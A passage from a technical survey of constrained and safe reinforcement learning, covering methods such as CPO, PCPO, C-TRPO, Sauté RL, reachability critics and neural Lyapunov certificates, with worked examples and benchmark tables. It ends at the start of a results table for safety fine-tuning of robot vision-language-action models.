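3. Limit the change in the policy by requiring ½xᵀHx ≤ δ. The matrix H measures how strongly the weights affect the action probabilities. The changes that satisfy this limit form the trust region.
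4. Find the x in the trust region with the largest g_r · x for which J_C + g_c · x ≤ d.
5. Shorten this step until estimates from the batch confirm that the new policy satisfies both limits.
6. If no x in the trust region can bring the cost within budget, ignore the reward and step along −H⁻¹g_c, which lowers the cost fastest for a given change in the policy.

The solution in step 4 has the form

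x = s·H⁻¹(g_r − λg_c)

With one cost, the algorithm only has to find two numbers, s and λ, however many weights the network has. It calculates λ from scratch for each update, so λ doesn't lag behind the policy as an ordinary multiplier does.

At a speed of 1.8 in the speed example, the cost is 3.24 and its slope is 3.6. The remaining budget of 0.76 allows the speed to rise by 0.76/3.6 ≈ 0.21, to 2.01. The cost at that speed is 4.04, slightly over budget because the true cost curves upwards. The next update corrects almost all of this error, so the total excess is about 0.04, compared with 17 with the multiplier.

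Achiam and colleagues proved a limit on how far one update can overshoot:

J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·ε_C / (1 − γ)²

Here ε_C is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. The bound is loose: with γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.0001, it allows an excess of up to 140 × ε_C. If each step has a cost of 0 or 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100, so for ε_C = 1 the bound rules out nothing. Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that keeps every policy within the budget if the first policy is feasible. Its steps would be too small to be practical when γ is close to 1, so CPO uses the trust region instead.

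The bound also assumes that the algorithm solves the problem in step 4 with exact costs and advantages. If a noisy batch gives an estimated cost of 2.2 at a speed of 1.8, CPO allows a speed of 2.3, where the true cost is 5.29. Milosevic and colleagues identify noisy cost advantages as one reason why CPO tends to overshoot and oscillate. Another is that the budget doesn't affect the updates until the policy's cost is close to it, so earlier updates can move the policy directly toward the limit.

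Achiam and colleagues suggest leaving a safety margin by adding to each step's cost a learned model's estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state soon. The cost limit then applies to this larger total. In their experiments, this almost completely made up for CPO's approximation errors.

### Projecting the update or the action

CPO looks for the best step that satisfies the trust-region and cost limits at once. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) introduces PCPO, which splits the update in two. PCPO first takes the best step for reward within the trust region, then moves to the nearest weights whose predicted cost is within its limit, so it needs no separate recovery step.

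The table compares the two methods on the two-weight example from the previous section, with g_r = (3, 4) and g_c = (1, 0). For simplicity, H is the identity matrix and δ = 0.125, which limits the length of a step to 0.5.

| Cost relative to budget | CPO step | Predicted change in return | PCPO step | Predicted change in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 under | (0.10, 0.49) | +2.26 | (0.10, 0.40) | +1.90 |
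| 0.2 over | (−0.20, 0.46) | +1.23 | (−0.20, 0.40) | +1.00 |
| 0.6 over | (−0.50, 0) | −1.50 | (−0.60, 0.40) | −0.20 |

When a feasible step exists, CPO gains more return than PCPO. In the last row no such step exists, so CPO can only recover, and it is still 0.1 over budget afterwards. PCPO reaches the budget and loses less return, but its step of length 0.72 ends outside the trust region, and the linear predictions are less reliable there. Accordingly, Yang and colleagues' bound on the violation grows with the amount by which the old policy was over budget.

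Yang and colleagues tested PCPO on two robot tasks and two traffic-control tasks, and reported about 3.5 times less constraint violation and around 15% more reward than earlier methods. PCPO did not have that reward advantage in Milosevic and colleagues' later comparison. On HalfCheetah, its total excess was only 81, but its return was less than half of CPO's.

Chow and colleagues divide the budget among individual steps. They use a Lyapunov function, a tool that control engineers normally use to prove stability, to turn one limit on the total cost into a limit for every state. In the simplest version, an action's predicted total cost may exceed that of the old policy's action in the same state by at most

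ε = (1 − γ)(d − J_C)

With γ = 0.99, a budget of 25 and a current cost of 15, ε is 0.1. Over an endless episode, discounted extra costs of 0.1 per step add up to 0.1/0.01 = 10, which equals the unused budget. If the old policy is feasible and the predictions are accurate, the new policy is therefore also feasible.

An algorithm can enforce these limits in two ways. One projects the network's weights, using the average of the limits over sampled states. With the simple ε above, this is the same as CPO without the backward search. The other projects each action. If the network proposes action a and the old policy would choose a_B, a final layer outputs

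a − g · max(0, g · (a − a_B) − ε) / ‖g‖²

where g is the slope of the predicted cost with respect to the action. Training passes gradients through this layer, and the layer stays in the controller afterwards. Both versions can reuse old data, which CPO cannot easily do. Chow and colleagues tested them on simulated robots and on a real robot that had to avoid obstacles, and report a better balance of performance and safety than with CPO or a Lagrange multiplier. The guarantee fails if the cost critic is wrong, so they add an update that lowers the cost after a violation.

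### A trust region that contains only safe policies

Milosevic and colleagues' own method, C-TRPO, changes how the algorithm measures the distance between policies. Distance increases faster as the cost approaches the budget, and any policy over the budget counts as infinitely far away. With exact costs, every policy in the trust region is therefore feasible. In practice, C-TRPO works with an approximation that replaces H with

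H + (β / (d − J_C)) · g_c g_cᵀ

The added term makes steps along g_c count as longer when little budget is left, so the update turns away from the limit before reaching it. Here are the two-weight example's steps with β = 1:

| Budget left | CPO: change in cost / return | C-TRPO: change in cost / return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.30 / +2.50 | +0.17 / +2.26 |
| 0.1 | +0.10 / +2.26 | +0.03 / +2.05 |
| 0.01 | +0.01 / +2.03 | +0.004 / +2.01 |

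The budget has no effect on CPO in the first row, and CPO uses all of the remaining budget in the other two. C-TRPO uses about a sixth, a third and a little over a third of the remaining budget in the three rows, respectively. Setting β close to zero turns C-TRPO into CPO.

C-TRPO keeps the policy away from the budget by changing only the path that training takes. A log barrier in the objective also keeps the policy away from the budget, but it changes which policy is best. Milosevic and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients and infinitely small steps, C-TRPO training that starts from a feasible policy never leaves the feasible set and converges to the best feasible policy. The proof assumes that the policy can represent any choice of action probabilities.

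Because the costs are estimated, the policy can still cross the limit. When it does, C-TRPO trains the policy only to lower the cost until the cost has fallen to 80% of the limit. Milosevic and colleagues found that adding this margin to CPO made it safer too, but C-TRPO without the margin still exceeded the limit by less in total than CPO with it.

The table shows results after 10 million steps, as trimmed averages over five runs. RacecarCircle is a navigation task with a simulated car.

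| Method | HalfCheetah: return / final cost / total excess | RacecarCircle: return / final cost / total excess |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 3,034 / 23.2 / 3,340 | 30.9 / 31.7 / 6,322 |
| PPO with PID multiplier | 3,036 / 26.5 / 2,094 | 8.1 / 33.3 / 2,574 |
| CPO | 2,824 / 23.1 / 1,142 | 29.8 / 23.1 / 2,247 |
| PCPO | 1,228 / 17.0 / 81 | 6.9 / 15.8 / 4,060 |
| P3O | 3,020 / 27.0 / 228 | 0.9 / 13.1 / 1,368 |
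| C-TRPO | 2,834 / 20.0 / 105 | 30.3 / 21.7 / 1,466 |

C-TRPO matched CPO's return on both tasks, with 91% less excess on HalfCheetah and 35% less on RacecarCircle. P3O, which penalizes only predicted excess, was slightly safer during training on RacecarCircle but learned almost nothing. On CarButton, where no method earned much reward, C-TRPO's total excess was 6,300, slightly more than CPO's 6,067, and the PID multiplier had the lowest, 3,256. C-TRPO depends on accurate cost estimates, and its total excess increased when Milosevic and colleagues added noise to the cost critic.

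### Updates that allow for uncertain weights

Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPO*, change the gradient instead of the trust region. Early in training, a small change in the weights can turn a safe policy into a dangerous one, and the algorithm has too little data to know which changes would do so. SHAPO first finds a nearby set of weights at which the policy should perform worse. It computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights:

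θ_new = θ + step along ∇L(θ + e), where e lowers L as much as possible within a small trust region

L is the penalised objective, and the size of the small trust region determines how pessimistic the update is.

Mani and colleagues analysed the effect on a single action drawn from a normal distribution. If the action is three standard deviations from the mean and e shifts the mean by 0.1 standard deviations, SHAPO's gradient is about 30% larger than the ordinary one when the action turned out badly and about 24% smaller when it turned out well. For an action only one standard deviation away, the gradient changes by about 1% in either case. SHAPO therefore responds more strongly to rare bad actions and reinforces rare good ones more slowly. But the setting that most often worked best in the experiments was much smaller, and would increase the gradient for the rare bad action by only about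 4%.

Mani and colleagues added SHAPO to four existing methods: CPO, CRPO, a PID multiplier and Sauté RL, which gives the policy its remaining budget as an extra input. They tested on two Safety Gym navigation tasks with a budget of 10 and two walking tasks in which each fall counted as a violation, with five runs per setting. SHAPO improved safety, return or both in every comparison. They tuned SHAPO's two extra hyperparameters but left the original methods at their standard values, which favours SHAPO somewhat.

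They also looked at the episodes with the highest cost. On Ant, only the SHAPO versions consistently lowered the 95th percentile of episode cost. On Walker2d, a two-legged robot, that percentile stayed near 1, so they reported the 80th percentile, which decreased. In these tasks a fall ends the episode, so each episode's cost is either 0 or 1. The percentiles therefore measure how often the robot falls, not how severe its worst accidents are.

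Applying SHAPO only to the policy clearly reduced violations, but applying it only to the critic did not make exploration safer and sometimes led to more violations. On one navigation task, SHAPO increased training time from 85 to 100 minutes.

### Choosing exploratory actions within a budget

Off-policy methods can limit cost at the moment they choose an action. COX-Q shifts the policy's average action towards actions that may bring more reward, according to an optimistic estimate. How it does this depends on the predicted cost:

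- **Within budget:** it follows the reward gradient alone.
- **Over budget:** it starts from g_r − λg_c and projects out any part that would lower the reward or raise the cost, as in the previous section.

These are gradients with respect to the action, not the network's weights, so the projection affects only which data the algorithm collects. COX-Q also shortens the shift if the full shift would take the predicted cost over the budget. For example, if the predicted cost is 9, the budget is 10 and the chosen direction raises the cost by 4 per unit, the shift can be at most 0.25. If recent training costs have been too high, the algorithm lowers the maximum shift everywhere.

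On four walking and running tasks with a cost limit of 5, the method kept training costs near or below the limit, especially in the middle and later stages. It made little difference on navigation tasks, where the gradients conflicted in fewer than 10% of early steps. Li and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle on those tasks was underestimated costs.

They also tested COX-Q in simulated traffic. The table gives the number of collisions and departures from the road, separately for about 500,000 training steps and 2,000 test episodes. ORAC explores optimistically without a cost limit, and the version tested here uses the same kind of critics as COX-Q. CAL is Wu and colleagues' method with a safety margin on the cost critic.

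| Scenario | ORAC: training / test | CAL: training / test | COX-Q: training / test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 3,215 / 100 | 1,544 / 193 | 1,665 / 103 |
| Intersection | 3,589 / 19 | 739 / 24 | 1,123 / 14 |
| T-junction | 3,837 / 33 | 1,675 / 36 | 1,794 / 21 |

COX-Q had 48–69% fewer unsafe events in training than ORAC. CAL had even fewer in all three scenarios, but its final policies were less safe than COX-Q's. These results suggest using COX-Q for training in simulation and CAL for training on a real car, although more than 700 accidents would rule out both on a public road. Each method had only one training run, so the small differences may be due to chance.

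### Starting from a safer place

An engineer can also reduce violations by changing how training starts. The table shows several such changes applied to the speed example, with an ordinary multiplier and learning rates of 0.1.

| Starting speed | Starting λ | Budget during training | Total excess over 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 16.7 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 for ten updates, then 4 | 6.5 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 4 | 8.9 |
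| 1.8 | 0 | 4 | 16.7 |
| 1.8 | 1.5 | 4 | 1.1 |

Tightening the budget early makes λ rise sooner but slows the robot for a while. Starting λ at its ideal value of 1.5 has limited benefit because λ falls to 0.67 while the robot is still slow. A much higher starting value avoids this but can reduce reward. When Achiam and colleagues started λ at 1,000 on two simple tasks, the policies stayed within budget, but their returns could be much lower.

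Starting from a safe speed of 1.8 makes no difference if λ starts at zero, because the robot then accelerates exactly as before. A safe starting policy also needs a suitable λ, or a method such as CPO that limits each update. The guarantees for C-TRPO and for Chow and colleagues' updates require a feasible policy in any case.

Pretraining in simulation can supply the policy, the multiplier and trained critics together, as in the last row. The benefit depends on how closely the simulator matches the real robot. If the real robot brakes less well than the simulated one, the same policy will have a higher cost on the real robot, and the critics will underestimate that cost. An engineer can allow for this by pretraining with a smaller cost budget and raising it only after measuring costs on the real robot.

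## Enforcing safety in every state rather than on average

Most of the methods so far limit the average cost, so a policy can meet the budget by being safe from some starting places and unsafe from others. Suppose the delivery robot starts half of its trips in a yard and half in a corridor, and has two routes from each:

| Start | Route | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yard | Fast | 10 | 8 |
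| Yard | Slow | 4 | 0 |
| Corridor | Fast | 6 | 8 |
| Corridor | Slow | 5 | 0 |

With a budget of 4, the best policy takes the fast route from the yard and the slow route from the corridor. Its average cost is exactly 4, but every trip from the yard has a cost of 8, twice the budget. The fast route adds 0.75 reward per unit of cost from the yard and 0.125 from the corridor, so training with any penalty weight between those values produces this policy.

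In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) trained controllers for a simulated double pendulum with CPO and with TRPO plus a Lagrange multiplier. Both methods kept the average safety cost within the budget, but the controllers favored the task from some starting positions and safety from others. In some episodes the pendulum behaved much as it did without any safety term.

A state-wise constraint rules this out because it applies at every step:

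h(s_t) ≤ 0 for every t

The function h is positive in unsafe states. For a robot that must stay at least 0.3 metres from obstacles, h could be 0.3 minus the distance to the nearest obstacle. Enforcing safety in every state requires a separate constraint for each state. A robot's state can take infinitely many values, so an algorithm can't store a multiplier for each constraint.

### A multiplier for each state

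A network can supply the multipliers instead. It takes the state as input and outputs a penalty weight λ(s), and the objective becomes

J_R − E_s[ λ(s)F(s) ]

where F(s) is the predicted future cost from state s minus a small tolerance. In the example, the slow route becomes the better choice once λ exceeds 0.75 in the yard or 0.125 in the corridor, and a network can output a different value for each.

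Feasible actor-critic (Ma et al., 2021) trains the multiplier network by dual ascent, moving its weights along the average of F(s)∇λ(s). Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this oscillates even more than a single multiplier. Like a single multiplier, the network lags behind the policy. In addition, raising λ in a dangerous state also raises it in similar states that are safe, and when the policy changes and visits different states, the network can forget penalties that are still needed.

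Dual ascent on a network's weights also takes steps of the wrong size. For example, suppose a network has one weight, λ(x) = wx, and there are two states, x = 1 and x = 3, of which only the second violates its constraint, with F = 1. With a step size of 0.1, λ should rise by 0.1 at x = 3 and stay the same at x = 1.

| Update | Change in λ at x = 1 | Change in λ at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | 0 | +0.10 |
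| Dual ascent on the weight | +0.15 | +0.45 |
| Least-squares fit to the intended values | +0.03 | +0.09 |

The fit is the first of two changes in Zhang and colleagues' method, ALaM. The algorithm calculates a target for each sampled state,

λ_target(s) = max( 0, λ(s) + ρF(s) )

and trains the multiplier network to match it by ordinary regression. The second change is a quadratic penalty, as in the augmented Lagrangians described earlier but with a separate value for each state. The policy minimises

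−J_R + E_s[ λ(s)m(s) + (ρ/2)m(s)² ], m(s) = max( F(s), −λ(s)/ρ )

As with a single multiplier, the effective penalty weight is max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s)). Here, this value is also the training target for the network that outputs λ(s). If λ(s) = 0.5, F(s) = 0.3 and ρ = 2, the policy immediately trains with a penalty weight of 1.1, before the network has learned to output it. The algorithm raises ρ by 1% at a time, up to a maximum of 5, while violations remain large.

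Zhang and colleagues tested ALaM with SAC on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five runs each. Feasible actor-critic and SAC with a single multiplier oscillated strongly. A PID multiplier and an older augmented method oscillated less, but often had lower returns. ALaM had the best combination of return and safety across all eight tasks. When the team kept the quadratic penalty but trained the network with dual ascent instead, the oscillations grew and both return and safety got worse.

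The learned multipliers also made physical sense. λ rose around each obstacle as the robot's speed increased, since a faster robot needs more room to brake. At high speed, the network in feasible actor-critic assigned a high penalty nearly everywhere.

The constraint in these experiments is looser than "safe in every state". Each unsafe step has a cost of 1, and the discounted total can be as high as 0.1. If γ = 0.99, an unsafe step 230 steps ahead adds just under 0.1, so a policy that is certain to cause that one unsafe step still satisfies the constraint. The convergence proof assumes that return is concave and F convex in the policy, which is rarely true for a robot. In a state from which every policy fails, F(s) stays positive, so each target for λ(s) is higher than the last.

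### Adding the remaining budget to the policy's input

An ordinary policy sees only the current state, so it can't be more careful after an expensive start to the episode. Sauté RL adds the remaining budget z to the policy's input. Without discounting, z starts at d and falls by the cost of each step:

z_{t+1} = z_t − c_t

The reward stays the same while z, the remaining budget, is at least 0. Once z is negative, every step earns −n instead, where n is a large number. Suppose the budget is 4 and the robot has already incurred costs of 1 and 2. A shortcut with a cost of 2 would take z from 1 to −1 and replace all later rewards with −n, so the robot does better by taking a detour. At the start of the episode, the same shortcut would have left z at 2 and the rewards unchanged.

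These changes affect only the environment, so any standard algorithm can train the policy. Sootla and colleagues prove that if the penalty is infinite and some policy can avoid it, the best policy stays within the budget with probability 1. This is much stronger than a limit on the average, and with a budget of 0 it forbids any cost at all. (Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' method, which feeds multipliers to the policy, guarantees only long-run averages.)

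On a pendulum task with a budget of 30, PPO, TRPO and SAC all stayed within the budget in every test episode when combined with Sauté RL, while the Lagrangian versions and CPO exceeded it in some episodes. However, each test had 100 episodes, and a policy that exceeds the budget 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of staying within it in all 100. On Safety Gym navigation tasks, a few episodes with Sauté RL exceeded the budget. In a few others, safety took such priority over the task that the average return fell below that of the Lagrangian method.

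The extra input matters most when episodes start in different places. Without it, the policy for the double pendulum left much of its budget unused and performed much worse, because it had to act cautiously in case the budget was nearly gone. Removing the input made little difference on the single pendulum, which always started near the same position. Sootla and colleagues also trained a policy on budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100, and it could then follow different budgets without retraining.

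On the double pendulum, raising the penalty n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes over budget, but values of 10,000 and above increased it again, probably because such large penalties disrupt training. The method doesn't limit violations during training. It also requires the robot to measure its costs while operating. A robot that can't detect light contacts, for instance, will overestimate its remaining budget.

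### How large the penalty has to be

Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, also add the running cost to the state, but they scale the penalty with the cost. An episode with total cost D loses nothing if D ≤ d and loses λD otherwise. They prove that the resulting policy meets the average budget if

λ ≥ (R_free − R_safe) / (d − K)

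R_free is the best return with no constraint, and R_safe is the best return if every episode must stay within d. K is the highest average cost a policy can incur from episodes within d, counting all other episodes as 0.

The proof compares the trained policy with the best policy that never exceeds d. That policy incurs no penalty and scores R_safe, so the trained policy must score at least R_safe after penalties. The trained policy's return before penalties is at most R_free, so its average penalty is at most R_free − R_safe. Dividing by λ limits the average cost from episodes over budget to d − K. Episodes within budget add at most K, so the total average cost is at most d.

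In the yard example, R_free = 8, R_safe = 4.5 and K = 0, because every route has a cost of either 0 or 8. The threshold is therefore 3.5/4 = 0.875. At that weight the robot always takes the slow route. Weights between 0.125 and 0.75 also meet the average budget, but they produce the unsafe policy from the start of this section. The threshold is thus sufficient but not necessary for meeting that budget.

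The formula fails if a policy can use exactly the whole budget in every episode. In the speed example, a speed of 2 always costs 4, so K = d and the threshold is infinite. A second theorem avoids this problem. It guarantees that at most a fraction α of episodes exceed the budget if

λ ≥ (R_free − R_safe) / (αd)

For α = 0.05, the speed example gives 9/0.2 = 45.

A designer doesn't know R_safe before training, so Jiang and colleagues start with a large λ and cut it by 5% whenever no recent episode has exceeded the budget. They acknowledge that λ's starting value and lower limit may need tuning for each task. In a gridworld with costly pits and a budget of 2, both of their algorithms met the average budget after about 1,000 episodes. A Lyapunov method earned more reward, but its cost was more than twice the budget.

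Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, avoid very large penalties by using one that grows at a limited rate as violations accumulate. For problems with finitely many states, they prove that the total violation over T steps grows roughly in proportion to √T, so the average per step shrinks towards zero. Because the penalty is milder, the guarantee again covers only an average.

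### A critic for the worst future violation

A state can be safe now and still make a later crash unavoidable. Suppose a robot can brake at 2 m/s², so it needs v²/4 metres to stop from a speed of v. If it is five metres from a wall, it can stop in time at 4 m/s, which takes four metres, but at 6 m/s it needs nine metres and will hit the wall whatever it does. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) calls the set of states from which some policy can stay safe forever the "feasible set". These states are also called "recoverable", which avoids confusion with feasible policies.

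Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, finds these states with a value function for the worst future violation:

V_h(s) = max over t of h(s_t)

If h is minus the distance to the wall, the lowest V_h the robot can achieve from five metres away is v²/4 − 5. This is −1 at 4 m/s and +4 at 6 m/s. A state is recoverable if the lowest achievable V_h is zero or less.

A critic can learn V_h one step at a time, because the worst violation is either the present one or the worst one from the next state onwards:

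V_h(s) = max( h(s), V_h(s′) )

To make learning converge, algorithms usually train the critic on a discounted target:

(1 − γ)h(s) + γ max( h(s), V_h(s′) )

Discounting makes the critic miss violations that are far enough away. Suppose h is −1 until an unavoidable violation and +1 from then on. The discounted value k steps before the violation is 2γᵏ − 1. With γ = 0.99, this is negative at 69 steps or more, so the critic classifies the state as recoverable even though the violation is unavoidable. With γ = 0.999, this happens only at 693 steps or more.

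Training only to minimise V_h would keep the robot as far from walls as possible and ignore its task. Yu and colleagues instead maximise return from recoverable starting states, subject to V_h ≤ 0, and minimise V_h from all other states. Their loss, averaged over starting states, is

−V_R(s) + λ(s)V_h(s)

with a network for λ(s). In a state that isn't recoverable, λ(s) would again grow without limit, so they cap it at a high value. The reward then hardly counts in that state, and training makes the violation as small as it can, as intended. Yu and colleagues report competitive returns on Safety Gym with the constraints met, but the method still has to train a multiplier network, which tends to oscillate.

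*Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) uses the reachability critic as a switch, which removes the need for a multiplier. Q_h(s, a) is the worst violation that follows action a if the robot then acts as safely as possible.

- **If some action has Q_h ≤ 0:** training moves the policy towards higher reward among the actions with Q_h ≤ 0.
- **If every action has Q_h > 0:** training ignores the reward and moves the policy towards lower Q_h.

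The policy is a diffusion model, so it can cover several separate ranges of safe actions. In one test, a simulated quadrotor passed the obstacles on either side from nearly the same starting point. On tasks with quadrotors and a fighter jet, Li and colleagues report that their method had the best or nearly the best task performance and rarely classified unsafe states as safe. On two speed-limit tasks, it had the lowest cost of the methods compared.

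A switch selects the training objective by the sign of the critic's prediction, so an error in sign selects the wrong objective. If the true value is +0.2 but the critic predicts −0.1, training maximizes reward in a state where a violation is already certain. Li and colleagues therefore claim a hard constraint only for the problem they pose, and test the trained policy's safety experimentally. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) adds that training the policy jointly with its reward and reachability value functions can be unstable.

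The definition of V_h also assumes that the next state is certain. If a strong enough gust could push a drone into a wall from anywhere, no state would be recoverable in the strict sense. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead trains a function that predicts the probability of a future violation. Engineers have since applied reachability critics to large pretrained robot models.

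### Training a certificate with the controller

A certificate is a function that proves a controller safe or stable if it satisfies certain conditions in every state. The best known is the Lyapunov function, which works like the energy of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. If x is the machine's state, measured from its target, and x′ is the next state under the controller, then

- V(0) = 0,
- V(x) > 0 everywhere else, and
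- V(x′) < V(x) for every x other than 0.

If these conditions hold throughout a region, the machine can't leave any set of the form V(x) < c that lies well inside the region, because V would have to rise for that to happen. If the set contains no unsafe states, the machine stays safe from every starting point in the set.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, train one network as the controller and another as V. Each sampled state adds two hinge losses:

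L_positive = β max( 0, ρ min(‖x‖, κ) − V(x) )

L_decrease = max( 0, V(x′) − V(x) + δ )

The first loss is zero if V is large enough in states away from the target, and the second is zero if V falls by at least δ. Here β weights the first loss, and ρ and κ set how large V must be.

For example, suppose x is a robot's distance from a line and the controller's command is u = −θx. The next state is x′ = 1.2x + u, and V(x) = x². At θ = 0.1 and x = 2, the next state is 2.2, so V rises from 4 to 4.84. With δ = 0.1, the decrease loss is 0.94 and its slope with respect to θ is −8.8. A gradient step with a learning rate of 0.05 raises θ to 0.54. From x = 2, the next state is now 1.32, so V falls from 4 to 1.74 and the loss is zero.

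The margin can't be met close to the target. At x = 0.1, V is only 0.01, so it can't fall by 0.1. Ledesma Martin and Pauli face a related problem, that the decrease approaches zero near the target, so they leave a small area around it out of the proof.

A control barrier function b proves safety without requiring the machine to settle at a target. It is positive in the starting states and negative in unsafe ones, and it may fall by at most a fraction η per step. The corresponding losses are:

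- **Starting states:** max( 0, δ − b(x) )
- **Unsafe states:** max( 0, b(x) + δ )
- **States with b(x) ≥ 0:** max( 0, (1 − η)b(x) − b(x′) )

For the braking robot, b could be the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. At five metres and 4 m/s, b = 1. If the controller coasts for 0.1 seconds, the distance falls to 4.6 metres and b to 0.6. With η = 0.1, b should be at least 0.9, so the loss is 0.3. Full braking would keep b at 1. Yu and colleagues criticise hand-written barrier functions because these tend to rule out many recoverable states.

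### From zero loss to a proof

Zero loss on the sampled states does not prove that the conditions hold between them. If the conditions fail in 0.01% of the region, a random sample of 10,000 states has a 37% chance of missing that part completely. Covering the region with a fine grid quickly becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows, since 100 points per dimension means 10,000 points for two variables and a trillion for six.

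Training algorithms therefore search for violations by following the gradient of V(x′) − V(x) upwards from random states. They add any violations they find to the training data and train again. This search finds far more violations than random sampling does, but a failed search doesn't prove that none exist.

A verifier provides the proof by dividing the region into boxes and calculating an upper bound on V(x′) − V(x) in each one. If the bound is negative, the condition holds everywhere in that box. In the example above, with θ = 0.54, V(x′) = 0.4356x². For x between 1 and 2, V(x′) is at most 1.74 and V(x) is at least 1, so the simplest bound is 0.74, which is too loose to prove the condition. Splitting the box at 1.5 gives bounds of −0.02 and −0.51, which prove the condition for both halves.

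The limits are harder to calculate for a neural network. A ReLU unit, the most common building block, outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. An exact verifier has to check both cases for each unit that could do either within a box, so 20 such units have about a million combinations. Verifiers rule out many combinations at once, so they don't have to check most of them individually.

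Chang, Roohi and Gao began this line of work with *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019), which trained a controller and a Lyapunov network together and used a solver to find violations. Li, Zhong and colleagues pointed out in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) that this method doesn't ensure that the controller's command at the target keeps the machine there. The machine may drift away, so the convergence guarantee is invalid. Li and colleagues fix this by building the right command into the network's formula.

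### What verifiers can handle

Li and colleagues compared dReal, the solver used in much of the earlier work, with an extended version of α,β-CROWN, a verifier designed for neural networks.

| System | State variables | dReal | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 10.9 hours | 3.9 seconds |
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 25 minutes | 3.6 seconds |
| Path tracking, larger steering range | 2 | 1.9 minutes | 3.8 seconds |
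| Pole on a cart | 4 | No result | 21 hours |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | Not reported | 58 hours, partial proof |

Going from two state variables to four increased the time from seconds to almost a day. The partial proof for the quadrotor shows that it never leaves a certain set of states, but does not show that it reaches its target. The proof would still be enough to establish safety if the set contained no unsafe states.

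Li and colleagues had no proof that their controller for a quadrotor with 12 state variables satisfied the Lyapunov condition. More than a million simulated flights all reached the target, yet a longer gradient search could often still find states that violated the condition. Their ablation experiments also show that successful simulations are weak evidence that a certificate is valid. After only the first stage of training, the cart and the planar quadrotor passed the simulation test in every run, but the gradient search found violations in every run.

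More recent proofs also cover small systems. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) used dReal to certify a controller for a magnetically levitated ball with three state variables. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) verified a Lyapunov function for a pendulum in all four runs at each of three settings.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli (November 2026) worked with a pendulum and a path-tracking vehicle, each with two state variables. Their controllers had only 177 parameters. They first trained the controller to imitate a standard linear one, then trained V, and finally trained both together, because joint training from random weights often failed. Verification of the original training region succeeded within the 15-minute limit in 59 of 60 runs.

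Ledesma Martin and Pauli's best network for V is positive by construction, so only the decrease condition needs a loss and a proof. On the pendulum, it needed one round of training and verification in every run, compared with an average of 5.4 for an ordinary network. It also certified more than twice the area that a simple quadratic V did. On path tracking, it certified only 13% more area than the quadratic within the training region. When they extended the proof beyond that region without retraining, the quadratic certified more than twice the area that the network did.

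These systems are much smaller than those in most experiments with safety costs. Even the simple point robot in Sootla and colleagues' Safety Gym test has 46 state variables, mostly distance readings. The proofs also hold only for the equations given to the verifier. If the real motor is weaker or the road more slippery than in those equations, V may rise in states where the verifier proved that it falls.

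## Fine-tuning large pretrained robot policies with safety costs

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large pretrained network that takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs robot actions. Developers usually start with a network already trained on images and text, then train it to imitate recorded robot movements. One example, OpenVLA-OFT, has about 7 billion weights. Formal safety proofs are infeasible for a network that large, so engineers rely on costs, multipliers and critics.

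Safety training for a VLA starts from a policy that already works but sometimes acts unsafely. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a safety benchmark, reports violations by every model tested. Between 6% and 12% of episodes succeeded but included a violation, and 15–37% failed and included one. The stronger models were generally safer, and the paper suggests that safety is part of general skill in perception and control.

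Safety costs are also harder to compute from images. A simulator can provide the distance to every obstacle, but a camera image doesn't include those distances, so a person or another network has to estimate the danger from the image.

Fine-tuning can also damage existing skills. *SafeDojo* (2026) reports that WoVR, a method that trains only for task success, lowered success on one group of simulated tasks from 50.5% to 29%. The usual protection is to limit how far the policy moves from its starting point, using either PPO's clipping or a penalty for differing from the pretrained policy.

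### Fine-tuning with Lagrange multipliers

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, fine-tuned a VLA on the usual Lagrangian objective, with a separate budget and multiplier for each safety requirement. The starting model, SPOC, had learned by imitation in simulation. The simulated robot had to find an object in a home, pick one up, or do both in turn ("fetch"). The team drew on 150,000 simulated indoor scenes and a library of 800,000 objects. A robot that rarely meets a hazard gives the algorithm few costs to learn from, so they made sure that training included five kinds of hazard:

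- **Corners:** the robot gets stuck or collides repeatedly in a tight space.
- **Blind spots:** it hits an obstacle that it saw earlier but no longer sees.
- **Fragile collections:** it damages delicate items near the target.
- **Critical points:** it makes a badly placed object fall, such as a knife on a table edge.
- **Dangerous equipment:** it touches something like a lit stove.

Each violation has a cost of 1. If a violation involves a sequence of events, the cost applies at the last step. For example, if the robot nudges a table and a knife falls a second later, the critic has to learn to attribute the cost to the nudge.

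Zhang and colleagues set each budget at 20% of the cost reached by FLaRe, a method that fine-tunes VLAs for task success alone. The table shows success rates and the average number of violations per episode.

| Method | Find: success / cost | Pick up: success / cost | Fetch: success / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
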